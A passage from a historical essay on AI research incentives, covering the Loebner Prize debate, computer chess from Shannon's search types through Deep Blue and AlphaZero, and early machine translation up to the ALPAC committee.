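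Goostman was already one of the four Loebner finalists in 2005, according to *It's That Time of Year Again* (Stern, 2005). It was a finalist again in 2008, when Kevin Warwick, who later helped run the 2014 event, held the contest at Reading. *Computers Take the Turing Test for Artificial Intelligence, But Fall Short* (Strickland, 2008) reported that none of the five programs reached the 30% mark that year, although each fooled at least one judge.

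### Shieber's case against the prize

Shieber argued that a technology prize is useful only if its purpose is clear and its task lies just beyond what current technology can do. His model was the Kremer Prize. In 1959 the British industrialist Henry Kremer offered £5,000 for the first human-powered aircraft to fly a half-mile figure-eight course. According to Shieber, nobody was actively trying to build such an aircraft at the time, and the prize was meant to get people started. Engineers already understood aerodynamics, materials and the human body well enough to win without making a basic discovery. A team led by Paul MacCready won in 1977 with the *Gossamer Condor*, and by then several rivals were also flying substantial distances.

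An earlier flight prize set too hard a task, and nobody ever won it. The Paris newspaper *La Justice* offered it around 1912 for flying to Versailles and back under human power, at a time when a flight of one metre at a height of 10 centimetres was enough to win an award.

The Loebner Prize had the same problem as *La Justice*'s prize, but someone had to win it every year. Shieber illustrated the effect with an imaginary da Vinci prize, founded in 1492 for the highest human-powered flight. A clever man wins the first contest with springs on his shoes. The next contest is only a year away, too soon to invent the airfoil, so his rivals build bigger springs. Twenty-five years later everyone is still making springs, and the head of the committee announces that human flight has made little progress. Shieber was mocking a speech in which Epstein had said that the 1991 contest showed "little progress"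 since ELIZA. Leonardo, meanwhile, has been studying anatomy and the flight of birds, which will matter eventually but would not have helped anyone jump higher at the next contest.

Shieber did not think better rules would help. He thought any test easy enough for the programs of the day had to be so narrow that tricks would work better than scientific advances. He pointed to the Message Understanding Conferences, sponsored by DARPA (formerly ARPA), where programs extracted specified facts from short texts. Experts had worked on those tests for years, yet he said entrants were moving towards less sophisticated methods such as spotting keywords and matching templates.

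If he was right, a contest can go wrong in this way even when serious laboratories enter and the scoring is careful. But he made the point in a few sentences and gave no figures. A sponsor who needs facts from messages may also benefit from learning that a simple method finds them, though simple methods do harm when people mistake their success for progress on understanding language.

Shieber proposed replacing the Loebner Prize with an occasional prize for important discoveries, chosen by a panel of experts. This would have removed the incentive to use tricks that could win the contest without advancing AI, but it would have relied on expert opinion. A panel in the 1990s might well have passed over the neural networks that eventually led to language models.

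### Loebner's reply

Loebner answered in the same issue of *Communications of the ACM*, in a reply reprinted as *Why a Loebner Prize*. He said he mainly wanted to develop the Turing test, which people had discussed for decades without running. He also wanted to advance AI and to see whether one person's small effort could get a whole field moving. He insisted on an award every year so that entrants would know they were competing with each other rather than with "someone's idea of the perfect program". Weak early winners did not worry him, because he expected them to encourage others to enter.

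He had two answers to the story about springs. He argued that entrants had time to work towards long-term goals because the prize would be offered every year. He also thought that detours can be useful. If people had tried hard to fly with springs, they might have understood stress and strain sooner, and Mozart, who complained in 1781 that a mail coach had hurt his backside, might have had a more comfortable journey.

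The contest's later history counts against his first answer. An entrant could spend ten years on a serious program, but the annual award paid nothing for unfinished work, and programs that took little work kept winning. In 1992 the number of entries fell from six to three, and Weintraub won again with the same strategy under the topic "men vs. women". By 1995 he had won four of the first five contests. Jason Hutchens, who programmed the 1996 winner, then wrote an article called "How to pass the Turing test by cheating". A slide from the University of St Andrews lecture *The problem with the Loebner Prize* quotes the article.

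Richard Wallace won in 2000, 2001 and 2004 with ALICE. Salon's *Artificial stupidity, Part 2* (2003) describes ALICE as a very long list of canned answers with no memory of what the user said a moment earlier. Steve Worswick wrote Mitsuku, the last champion, in AIML, the language Wallace had created for ALICE. Entrants were therefore still winning with canned answers 28 years after the first contest, though with many more of them.

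Loebner's second answer is slightly stronger. Wallace released AIML as free software, so other people could build chatbots with it, but this was a small result for nearly three decades of contests. The language models that passed the test in 2025 and 2026 came from research that the prize did nothing to encourage.

### The break with AI researchers

Dennett tried to save the contest by changing its rules. He and Danny Bobrow, a computer scientist, proposed a qualifying round modelled on the compulsory figures that ice skaters once had to perform. Programs would have to work out what pronouns referred to, or follow arguments with unstated premises, before they could compete in the public show. Loebner refused, and Dennett and other members of the committee resigned. Dennett later told Salon that no laboratory would spend years on a program that really understood language and then enter it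 in a contest that a hobbyist could win with a trick. The reporter thought a laboratory would risk little besides embarrassment by entering.

Marvin Minsky was harsher. In 1995, he posted a message online calling the prize an "obnoxious and unproductive annual publicity campaign" and offering $100 to the first person who got Loebner to abolish it, according to Salon's *Artificial stupidity* (2003). Loebner pointed out that he would end the contest only when a program won the grand prize. Minsky would then owe the winner $100, so Loebner announced him as a co-sponsor.

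The contest continued without most of its early supporters. At the third contest, judges still had to keep to set topics, including pets and bad marriages (Education Week, 1994). The organisers dropped this restriction in 1995. At Dartmouth College in 2000, judges met six programs and four humans for about 15 minutes each (The Dartmouth, *College hosts computer IQ contest*, 2000). The equipment failures had prevented this format in 1991.

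Hosts rarely wanted the contest back. The Science Museum in London agreed to hold it for 44 years but withdrew after one. Loebner wrote in a letter to Salon (2003) that he could run the contest in his apartment, and he did so in 2004 and 2005.

The final contest, in September 2019, was part of a public event at Swansea University in Wales. Visitors could try 17 chatbots and knew that none was human, so the contest was no longer a Turing test. Swansea University's *Mitsuku wins 2019 Loebner Prize and Best Overall Chatbot at AISB X* (2019) records Worswick's fifth win, but nobody ever won the $100,000 prize.

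### What the prize cost

The NSF and Sloan Foundation grants for the first contest totaled about $80,000, more than fifty times the value of the award. This was a small sum for the field, though a researcher could have used it better. ARPA had given MIT about 27 times as much in 1963 alone, before adjusting for inflation. Loebner himself provided most of the rest of the contest's funding, and by 2003 he said he had spent more than $200,000.

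The prize drew little money and even less effort from researchers. The museum publicized more than 130 requests for application forms in 1991, but Epstein told Zimmer that the number of entries was not much higher than the six accepted. Nearly all the entrants were amateurs. Shieber called the prize "at best a diversion of effort and attention", yet he also wrote that AI researchers stayed away because they knew winning it would not advance the field. If so, it diverted very little of their effort. The prize influenced hobbyists, including Wallace, who said the annual award had motivated him. But he had already tried the grander theories of traditional AI and found them sterile, so the prize probably did not take him away from more valuable research.

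Loebner turned down Dennett's qualifying round, which would have made the contest better. But his decision did not misdirect AI research, because the laboratories that might have entered carried on with their own work.

The prize had a greater effect on what the public heard about AI. Seventy media representatives attended the first contest, and it made the front page of the *New York Times*. One newspaper ran the headline "Computer fools half of human panel", and another called the test a breakthrough. Weintraub advertised his program as the first to pass the Turing test until Dennett threatened to sue. Epstein misled people in both directions, saying that AI had made little progress in 25 years but also writing that thinking computers would be "a new race".

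No one surveyed readers about what they believed, and some journalists quickly corrected the record. Zimmer interviewed PC Therapist for *Discover* less than five months after the contest. When he congratulated the program and asked how it felt to be the most human computer on the planet, it repeated his question word for word.

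## Chess as the model problem of AI

AI researchers mostly ignored the Loebner Prize, but several founders of the field worked on chess. They hoped that a program that played well would show them how thinking works, and defeating a world champion became the sign of success. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining enormous numbers of positions. Critics complained that decades of work on this method had taught AI researchers very little.

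### What chess was supposed to teach

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), by Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, was the first article on the subject. Shannon conceded that the problem was perhaps "of no practical importance", but he hoped that solving it would help solve more significant ones. He listed eight kinds of machine that might follow, including machines for routing telephone calls, designing circuits, translating languages and orchestrating a melody. In all these tasks, answers range from better to worse, and finding a good one takes something like judgement as well as trial and error.

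Shannon gave four reasons for starting with chess. The game has exact rules and a clear goal, it is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult, and its separate squares and moves suit a digital machine. People also believed that playing it well required thinking, so a successful program would force them either to accept that a machine could think or to narrow their idea of thinking.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon University, with Cliff Shaw of the RAND Corporation, had a more ambitious aim. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011), the fullest history of the subject, reports that Newell and Simon wanted a program to choose good moves for the right reasons, and valued computer chess only as a way of simulating human thought. Their 1958 program with Shaw combined systematic search with rules of thumb from chess strategy (Computer History Museum,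 *The Minimax Algorithm and Alpha-Beta Pruning*). Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". He and Newell also predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years.

The best-known argument for chess came from the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod. In 1965, when he had to justify playing correspondence chess on an expensive computer at a Moscow physics institute, he said that chess was the *Drosophila* of AI, referring to the fruit fly on which geneticists did much of their early work. McCarthy (1989) explained in *Some Drosophilae of Artificial Intelligence* that elephants are more useful than fruit flies, but a geneticist can keep 1,000 flies in a bottle and breed a new generation in two weeks. Geneticists do this to learn about heredity, not to breed better flies. Chess was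 likewise meant to be a convenient subject for experiments whose results would apply elsewhere.

Ensmenger points out that choosing a convenient organism shapes what scientists study. Fruit flies were well suited to studying how parents pass on traits, so this branch of genetics flourished while embryology was neglected. Chess was convenient for AI research because many early programmers played it, and it had a standard notation, a large stock of recorded games, and books that already assigned numerical values to the pieces. Go, a board game with equally simple rules, had few players outside Asia, and Ensmenger thinks AI might have developed quite differently if researchers had chosen it.

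### Searching everything or searching selectively

No computer can play perfect chess by working through every possible game. Shannon estimated about 30 legal moves in a typical position, which gives roughly 1,000 possibilities after one move by each side and 10¹²⁰ over a 40-move game. A program therefore has to stop looking ahead long before the end of the game and estimate who is winning. Shannon suggested a formula that counts nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn. It subtracts half a point for each badly placed pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each available move. The king counts 200 points, so checkmate outweighs everything else.

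Shannon then described two ways of looking ahead. A Type A program examines every move, every reply and so on to a fixed depth. He expected it to be slow and weak. Looking three moves ahead for each side would produce about a billion positions, and a machine that scored a million a second would need more than 16 minutes per move. The program would also sometimes stop in the middle of an exchange. If White's queen has just captured Black's queen, the formula scores White as far ahead, although Black is about to recapture.

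A Type B program follows forcing lines, such as a series of captures, until the position settles, and ignores moves that look pointless. Strong players seemed to think this way. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud, and in the example Shannon reproduced, a master considered only 44 positions before choosing a move. But a Type B program may discard the best move, since a brilliant sacrifice looks like a blunder at first.

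Shannon favoured selective search (Type B) because he thought it would play better on the machines he expected. Ensmenger presents Type B as an attempt to imitate human intelligence, but Shannon was less committed to imitation than this suggests. He wrote that there was no need to design the program "in our own image" and that it should use more raw calculation than a person would, because computers are fast and accurate but poor at analysis.

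### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

Both types of program choose moves by minimax, a procedure that assumes each player will make the move that is best for that player. High scores are good for White, so White picks the move with the highest value and Black picks the reply with the lowest. In Shannon's illustration, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, and the values of White's moves are +1, −7 and −6. The table keeps those values but uses invented scores for the nine end positions.

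| White's move | Score after reply 1 | Score after reply 2 | Score after reply 3 | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +1 | +5 | +1 |
| B | −7 | 0 | +3 | −7 |
| C | +4 | −6 | +2 | −6 |

Move A is worth +1 because Black would answer it with the second reply. Moves B and C could score higher for White, but only if Black makes a mistake, so White plays A. A deeper search repeats this over more layers, working back from the end positions to the present one.

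Several researchers noticed in the 1950s that a program can reach the same decision without scoring every position. Suppose it has scored move A at +1 for White. The first reply to B gives −7. Black can therefore hold White to −7 or worse, so B cannot beat A and the program skips B's other two replies. The first reply to C looks promising for White, but the second gives −6, so the program skips the third. It has scored six positions instead of nine. This method is called alpha-beta pruning, after the two limits the program tracks: the score White is already sure of, and the score to which Black can already hold White.

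The saving depends on the order. If the program had examined B first, then C and then A, it would have had to score all nine positions, because each new move would have beaten the last. If it had started with A and tried Black's strongest reply first under B and C, it would have scored only five. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, gives the general formula for this best case. With *W* moves in every position and a search *D* half-moves deep (a half-move is one turn by one player), the number of end positions for an even *D* is

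2 × *W*^(*D*/2) − 1.

For the small tree, the best case for alpha-beta is 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 end positions. Ensmenger puts the average number of legal moves in chess at 38. Six half-moves therefore lead to 38⁶ end positions, or about 3 billion, of which alpha-beta examines 2 × 38³ − 1, or about 110,000, in the best case. At Shannon's rate of a million positions a second, that reduces the search time from 50 minutes to about a ninth of a second.

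Alpha-beta greatly weakened Shannon's argument for Type B programs, which save time by examining only the moves that seem important and therefore sometimes miss the best one. Alpha-beta skips only moves that cannot change the result, so it always chooses the same move as a complete search to the same depth.

Programmers worked hard to find good move orders. One technique, iterative deepening, searches one half-move ahead, then two, then three, and uses the results of each pass to order the moves in the next. Marsland writes that early experimenters were surprised to find that the whole series of searches often took less time than a single search to the full depth.

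Searching to a fixed depth still caused errors. In one of Marsland's examples, a program is about to lose its queen to a bishop and can delay the loss by putting pawns in the way. After four pawn sacrifices, the queen's capture lies beyond the last position the program examines. The program then scores the position as if the queen were safe, although it will lose the queen as well as the pawns. Programmers reduced this "horizon effect" by extending the search wherever captures were still in progress, as Shannon had recommended for Type B, so strong Type A programs were never purely Type A.

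### Why contests favoured deeper search

The Turing test is close to pass-or-fail, but chess players already had a scale for measuring gradual improvement. By the 1960s, the US Chess Federation had adopted a rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, in which a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%. A program could enter tournaments, earn a rating and show a gain every year.

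In 1970 the computer scientist Monroe Newborn organised the first chess tournament just for computers, with eight entrants. Selective, or Type B, programs were still common. Even Chess 3.6, the latest version of a program David Slate and Larry Atkin first wrote in 1968–69, was "basically a Shannon type B program", they wrote, as quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)*. They compared it to a dinosaur on the point of extinction. Their next program, Chess 4.0, examined every move and won the North American championship in 1973. Ensmenger writes that programmers almost completely abandoned Type B after that.

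In the 1980 world championship, Chaos, one of the last selective programs, tied for first place with Belle, which Ken Thompson and Joe Condon had built at Bell Laboratories with special chess hardware. Belle won the play-off convincingly. Marsland called this perhaps the best evidence yet that a deeper search could make up for an apparent lack of chess knowledge. Another program, Blitz, began as a selective program, but its developers switched to examining every move when they got access to a Cray supercomputer. Renamed Cray Blitz, it won the next world championship in 1983.

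Thompson measured the advantage of depth by playing copies of Belle against each other, with some copies searching further ahead than others. His results, published in 1982, showed that each extra half-move added roughly 200 rating points, with smaller gains at the greatest depths. When alpha-beta works well, an extra half-move takes about six times as much computing on average. On these figures, each doubling of speed raised a program's rating by about 75 points. Ensmenger says that minimax improved linearly with hardware, which is true of the number of positions a program could examine, but its rating rose much more slowly. Still, programmers could rely on a faster machine to raise the rating without learning anything new about chess, while nobody could guarantee a similar gain from a new way of choosing promising moves.

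The Fredkin Prize rewarded the same kind of progress. Edward Fredkin of MIT established it in 1980, with awards in three stages. Belle's developers received $5,000 in 1983 when it earned a US master rating. Deep Thought, a machine from Carnegie Mellon, won $10,000 in 1989 for a rating of 2500, close to grandmaster level. The final award was $100,000 for beating the world champion. Marsland compares the scheme to the Kremer Prize for human-powered flight, which Shieber had held up as a model for the Loebner Prize. The stages were demanding but within reach, and engineers met them. Yet neither the ratings nor the prize depended on how a program chose its moves, which was what Newell and Simon had cared about.

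This is a slightly unusual case of Goodhart's law. Ratings remained an excellent measure of chess skill, but researchers were wrong to assume that better chess would come from a better understanding of thought.

Chess also helped AI researchers defend their field in public. After the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus mocked the chess programs of the 1960s, one of which had lost to a ten-year-old, researchers arranged for him to play MIT's MacHack, and he lost. The result had no bearing on his wider criticisms of AI. In the 1970s, when the critical Lighthill Report led to cuts in AI funding in Britain, chess offered steadier progress than work on language or reasoning.

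### Deep Blue

Deep Blue grew out of Deep Thought, which examined about 700,000 positions a second and in 1988 became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in tournament play. Part of its team moved to IBM in 1989–90 to build a machine that could beat the world champion. Kasparov defeated an early version in 1996. The 1997 machine had 30 main processors and 480 chips designed for chess, and could examine 200 million positions a second. It looked ahead an average of six to eight moves for each side, according to Ensmenger, and much further in forcing lines.

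Deep Blue was more complex than these numbers suggest, and it contained a lot of human chess knowledge that its builders had put in by hand. Its chips scored positions on about 8,000 features, and grandmasters helped IBM's engineers adjust the scoring and prepare its openings. It also ignored some unpromising moves deep in the search.

In May 1997 Deep Blue won two games against Garry Kasparov, lost one and drew three. This is weak evidence that it was the better player. If the two had been exactly equal and drawn half their games on average, Deep Blue would still have won a six-game match about 39% of the time. Ensmenger notes that it played too few games to earn a rating, and that IBM dismantled it immediately afterwards. Later programs, running on ordinary computers, removed any doubt that machines could outplay every human. But other researchers learned little from the match about why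 Deep Blue had won or which of its methods were worth keeping.

### Racing fruit flies

Within weeks of the match, McCarthy (1997) complained in *AI as Sport*, published in *Science*, that pursuing tournament victories had harmed the science. He wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing. They would have learned some science but would mainly have "very fast fruit flies".

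McCarthy complained that chess programmers had abandoned or never developed several mental methods that people use in chess and that programs also need for harder problems. One was selecting promising moves, and another was analogy. An early Soviet program could recognise that a move resembled one that had already failed in a similar position, and would then ignore it unless something important had changed. Later programs lacked this ability and spent most of their time rejecting the same bad moves millions of times. The third method was dividing a problem into parts. A person thinks about the king's side and the queen's side somewhat separately and then considers how they affect each other. McCarthy thought that on a board 8 squares by 32, people would play almost as well as usual, but existing programs would have so many moves to consider that they could not look far ahead.

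Ensmenger argues more broadly that minimax search came to dominate AI research in the mid-twentieth century and overshadowed other problems and techniques, but produced few theoretical insights. Geneticists found a second use for the real fruit fly. When mapping its chromosomes became routine, they brought in wild flies and used them to study whole populations. Computer chess, he writes, "had no such second act".

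The charge that chess yielded little theory is partly right. Marsland, who was sympathetic to computer chess, acknowledged in 1991 that game-playing programs were still the main use of alpha-beta pruning. But iterative deepening did spread. In 1985 the computer scientist Richard Korf adapted it to single-player problems such as the fifteen puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. Psychologists also learned a good deal about people from chess. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon reported that masters could rebuild a real position after a five-second look, but did little better than beginners when the pieces had been placed at random. They concluded that masters recognise familiar groups of pieces. Simon had hoped for this kind of discovery about thought, but it came from experiments on players, not from stronger programs.

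Shannon chose chess partly because people commonly believed that playing it well requires thinking, and the success of search tested that belief. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said in 1996 that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it did not. This weakened the case for treating chess skill as a sign of general intelligence, but it was still a discovery. Nobody knew it in 1950, and researchers could not have been sure of it until a machine played at the highest level.

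### The case for brute force

In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997) argued that Deep Blue was not really intelligent because it was so narrow. It could not recognise a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won. He rejected the usual reason, that it searched blindly, because any real explanation of intelligence has to build it from smaller steps that are not themselves intelligent. He also asked how anyone could know what goes on in a grandmaster's brain. If a grandmaster unconsciously compares a position with 10,000 remembered ones, the right one seems to come by insight, but a computer doing the same comparison would look mindless.

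McDermott answers people who dismiss search because it does not feel like thinking, but he does little to address McCarthy's concern about whether the methods would work on other problems.

Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning (in which programs learn by trial and error), went further and argued that search was the right lesson to learn from chess. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) wrote that over 70 years, general methods that use growing computing power had beaten methods based on human knowledge. In his account, researchers repeatedly build in what they know about a problem, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off and the eventual breakthrough comes from large-scale search or learning. He describes the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. On this view, McCarthy and others who wanted programs to play as people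 do were trying to take computer chess in the wrong direction.

Sutton is right that falling computer prices made search far more powerful than most people expected, Shannon included. But Deep Blue is only a partial example, because it combined massive search with thousands of features chosen by people, and Sutton notes that learning played little part in it. His argument also supports search and learning in general, and bears much less on whether tournament chess was a good way to discover them. In 2019 he complained that AI researchers still had not thoroughly learned the lesson. If he was right, Deep Blue's victory had taught them little, and it is hard to maintain that chess had led the whole field into an obsession with brute force, as Ensmenger's broader claim suggests.

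### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Critics of computer chess had long hoped that Go would be a better subject. In a preface to a book on computer chess, Thompson (1990) wrote that Go might become the *Drosophila* of AI "where chess has failed". Go allows up to 361 moves in a position, so examining every line of play soon becomes impossible. A formula for judging who is winning is also very hard to write, so the shortcut that had worked in chess did not work in Go. When Ensmenger published his history in 2011, the best Go programs still played at the level of advanced amateurs.

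In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Its neural networks picked out promising moves and evaluated positions. DeepMind trained them first on records of human games and then on games AlphaGo played against itself. A Monte Carlo tree search used their output to choose which lines of play to explore.

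DeepMind then stopped training on human games, and in 2017 it introduced AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from only their rules. AlphaZero began with random play and improved by playing itself. For chess, it trained for nine hours on thousands of specialised processors. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, DeepMind reported in 2018 that AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest. The table compares AlphaZero's methods with Deep Blue's.

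| Part of the program | Deep Blue | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Looking ahead | Tree of possible moves and replies | Tree of possible moves and replies |
| Moves examined | Nearly all, with alpha-beta pruning | Mainly those its neural network rates as promising |
| Judging a position | Features chosen and adjusted by people | Neural network trained on its own games |
| Combining the scores | Minimax | Average over the positions explored |
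| Opening moves | Prepared with grandmasters | Learned from its own games |
| Positions per second | Up to 200 million | About 60,000 |

AlphaZero kept the basic scheme from Shannon's paper, in which a program looks some way ahead, scores the positions it reaches and works back to choose a move. It replaced hand-written scoring with learned scoring and nearly complete search with selective search, which made it in effect a very strong Type B program. McCarthy was right that Go would require selective search. He also thought that programs would need an explicit way to divide the board into parts. AlphaZero's designers never supplied one, though its network may have learned to do something similar.

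In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to judge positions but kept the older search method, alpha-beta pruning, and the program became much stronger. In chess, at least, learning to judge positions worked alongside the search that McCarthy had blamed for displacing better ideas.

These methods have also worked outside games. In 2022 DeepMind used a version of AlphaZero to find new ways to multiply matrices, a basic operation in computing. In 2024 it combined AlphaZero's learning method with a language model in AlphaProof, which solved several problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Computer chess got something like the second act that Ensmenger said it lacked. However, the new methods came mainly from research on Go, neural networks and reinforcement learning. Chess contributed the older idea of searching and scoring, and later a convenient test.

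### Whether chess misdirected AI

Chess drew more effort and money than the Turing test. IBM spent millions of dollars on Deep Blue, and university groups in several countries worked on chess for decades. But Ensmenger's claim is about AI as a whole, and he gives no figures for chess's share of AI funding or papers. He mentions hundreds of academic papers and thousands of programs. Hundreds of papers over half a century would make chess an active specialty, and hobbyists and commercial developers wrote many of the programs. IBM might not have spent the Deep Blue money on other AI research. McCarthy suspected that big companies found it easier to justify chess as publicity than as a research tool.

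Government grants are harder to assess because the records may understate how much public money went to chess. McCarthy recalled telling a DARPA manager in the 1970s how a student's program for finding checkmates could help with recognising complex patterns in general. The manager accepted this but asked the student not to acknowledge DARPA's support in his dissertation. The story suggests that at least one important funder saw chess as an embarrassment, which would be odd if chess had dominated the field.

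Whether the methods of computer chess carried over to other problems depends on how broadly one defines them. The chips and hand-tuned scoring that Deep Blue used to win its 1997 match had little use elsewhere, and alpha-beta pruning remained mostly a technique for games. The broader idea of combining search with a way to evaluate partial solutions proved very valuable once programs could learn to do the evaluation themselves. In 1950, Shannon suggested a program that would adjust its own scoring according to the games it won, but he considered the methods he could think of impractical.

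Researchers probably could not have followed that course much sooner. The idea was already available. Arthur Samuel's checkers program was learning from experience in the 1950s, and in the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained a neural network to play backgammon at close to championship level, mostly through games against itself. But attempts to do the same for chess in the 1990s produced much weaker programs, and AlphaZero relied on computing power that nobody had then. More support for research on learning might have brought useful results earlier, though probably not a world champion.

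McCarthy proposed chess tournaments with severe limits on computing, such as one second per move with every program on the same model of computer, so that entrants could win only with better ideas. Organisers could have set such a limit in the 1970s. It would have stopped teams from raising their ratings with faster hardware, but it might not have revived the methods he wanted back. Alpha-beta saves work on any machine, and in 1976 Peter Jennings fitted a minimax chess program into about a kilobyte of memory. Programmers might have responded to the limit by writing more efficient versions of the same search.

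The case that chess misdirected research is fairly strong for computer chess as a specialty. From the early 1970s, its contests drew programmers away from questions about selection and analogy that the game was supposed to help answer, and the programmers could easily have run the contests differently. The claim remains unproved for AI as a whole, because nobody has shown that work on chess displaced much other research.

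## Fully automatic translation and the ALPAC report, 1954 to 1966

According to its grant records, the US government spent at least $12 million on machine translation in the decade or so before 1966. Many of the researchers it funded hoped to build a machine that would turn Russian into good English with no human help. In 1966 an official committee, ALPAC, reported that no such machine existed or was in prospect, and most of the funding soon stopped. Some critics say the goal kept researchers from building useful aids for translators. Others blame the committee for condemning the whole field because it had missed that goal.

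### The demonstration of January 1954

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed them in English. The story made the front page of the *New York Times* the next day. Leon Dostert of Georgetown University organised the project with IBM, and his colleague Paul Garvin, a linguist, devised the translation rules. *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, by the historian John Hutchins, reconstructs how the program worked.

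The program had six rules and a dictionary of 250 Russian words, stems and endings. Each dictionary entry had at most two English equivalents, and code numbers that specified which rule to apply and what to look for in nearby entries. The stem *ugl-*, for example, can mean "coal" or "angle". Its code made the computer check the next entry. If that was the ending *-a*, the computer found the number 222 there, which meant "take the second equivalent", and chose "angle". Another rule then translated the ending as "of" and put it before the noun.

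Garvin's dictionary contained only the words in his chosen sentences, and he fitted many of the codes to those sentences. The verb *yavlyayetsya* has many possible translations, but the program had only two, "appears" and "constitutes", and it chose between them by a code on the preceding word. "Vladimir" carried the code for "appears" and "understanding" the code for "constitutes". The computer could therefore print "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning" and "International understanding constitutes an important factor in decision of political questions", but it would have translated the verb after "Vladimir" as "appears" even in a sentence where "constitutes" was correct.

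Most of the sixty or so sentences followed a few patterns, such as "Starch is produced by mechanical methods from potatoes". None was a question or contained a negative or a subordinate clause. Hutchins accepts that with a bigger dictionary the program could have translated many more chemistry sentences of the same kinds. But a page of a real chemistry journal would have contained constructions that no rule covered and words with more than two meanings, so the demonstration gave very little evidence of how well the method would work on ordinary text.

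Dostert forecast that in "five, perhaps three, years" machines might be translating in important fields of several languages, and he guessed that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. At other times he was more careful. He compared the experiment to the Wright brothers' first flight and warned that nobody could yet put in a Russian book and get out an English one.

The demonstration was very effective at raising money. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gave Georgetown about $400,000 over three years, and later nearly $1.5 million more. The enlarged Georgetown team studied the 1954 codes for a few months before abandoning them. Hutchins thinks the publicity did lasting damage, because the public came to expect good machine translation within a few years, and many researchers assumed that high quality had to be the main goal and that aids for human translators were unimportant.

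### The box in the pen

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was the first person to hold a paid post in machine translation, at MIT in 1951, and by the end of the decade he was the field's best-known critic. *Report on the State of Machine Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1959), written for the US Office of Naval Research, called it unreasonable to aim at fully automatic high-quality translation, meaning translation as good as a qualified human translator's. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) set out his main argument with a simple story. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. "The box was in the pen." John is very happy.

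Suppose "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. Any reader of English picks the second without noticing the choice. A translation program has to make the same choice if the target language uses different words for the two. Grammar doesn't help, because "pen" is a noun in both senses and both fit the sentence equally well.

Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had launched the field, believed that a machine could work out a word's meaning from enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that only intelligent readers could do this. A program that linked "pen" with "inkstand" would correctly choose the writing tool in "The pen was in the inkstand", but it would wrongly make the same choice in "The inkstand was in the pen", where "pen" means a playpen. Readers understand both sentences because they know roughly how big pens, inkstands and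 playpens are, and no dictionary or program of the time contained such facts.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that someone could give the machine this knowledge. He thought this would take a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical", and that even an encyclopedia would not be enough. A person who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five and fewer than nine, without having memorised either fact. Nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw such inferences when it needed them.

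He also explained why researchers kept thinking they were nearly there. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible translations if each word has two English equivalents on average. If a program settles all but four words, and each of those has three equivalents, only 3⁴ = 81 possibilities remain, so more than 99% of the work seems finished. But the remaining four words are the hard ones, and may take many times the effort spent on the other sixteen. Bar-Hillel estimated that existing methods could not safely leave fewer than five or six such words in an average scientific sentence.

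Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how often sentences like the one about the pen occurred, and he expected some scientific articles to contain none. But even if they were rare, nobody knew where they would turn up, so a person would still have to check the whole translation before anyone could promise human quality. He was wrong that no "existing or imaginable" program could choose the right meaning of "pen", since today's language models do so easily. He was right about the foreseeable future, however, which mattered more to a funder in 1960.

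Bar-Hillel wanted researchers to accept post-editing, in which a person corrects the machine's output, and to work out the best division of labour between person and machine. He said the principles of a partly automated system were already well understood, and that researchers had misled themselves and their sponsors into waiting for "the real thing". He was a specialist telling a funder, at the time, that the famous target was a mistake and that a better one was available. The case against the Turing test lacks this kind of evidence.

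### The committee and its question

In October 1963 the director of the National Science Foundation (NSF) asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice on behalf of the NSF, the Department of Defense and the CIA. The academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which published its findings as *Language and Machines* (1966). The committee's chairman was John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who later made a similar attack on speech recognition research. The other members included the psychologist John Carroll, the linguist Eric Hamp and the computer scientist Alan Perlis. Two more members, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation but had lost faith in it, according to Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996). Active researchers in the field gave evidence to the committee but were not members.

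The committee recognised two good reasons for an agency to fund research on language and computers. The work might be intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to the agency's mission, or clearly promise to cut costs, improve performance or meet an operational need. Sponsors had mostly funded machine translation for the second reason, so the committee judged it on that basis, asking whether machines could help US scientists and officials read Russian documents more cheaply, quickly or accurately.

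These readers had little need of a machine, and the committee wrote that "there is no emergency in the field of translation." The Joint Publications Research Service, a government office, had 4,000 part-time translators under contract to work at home and used about 300 of them in an average month. More than 500 translators in the Washington area had registered for work. The government spent about $13 million a year in total on translation. A scientist could learn to read Russian in their own field in 200 hours or less.

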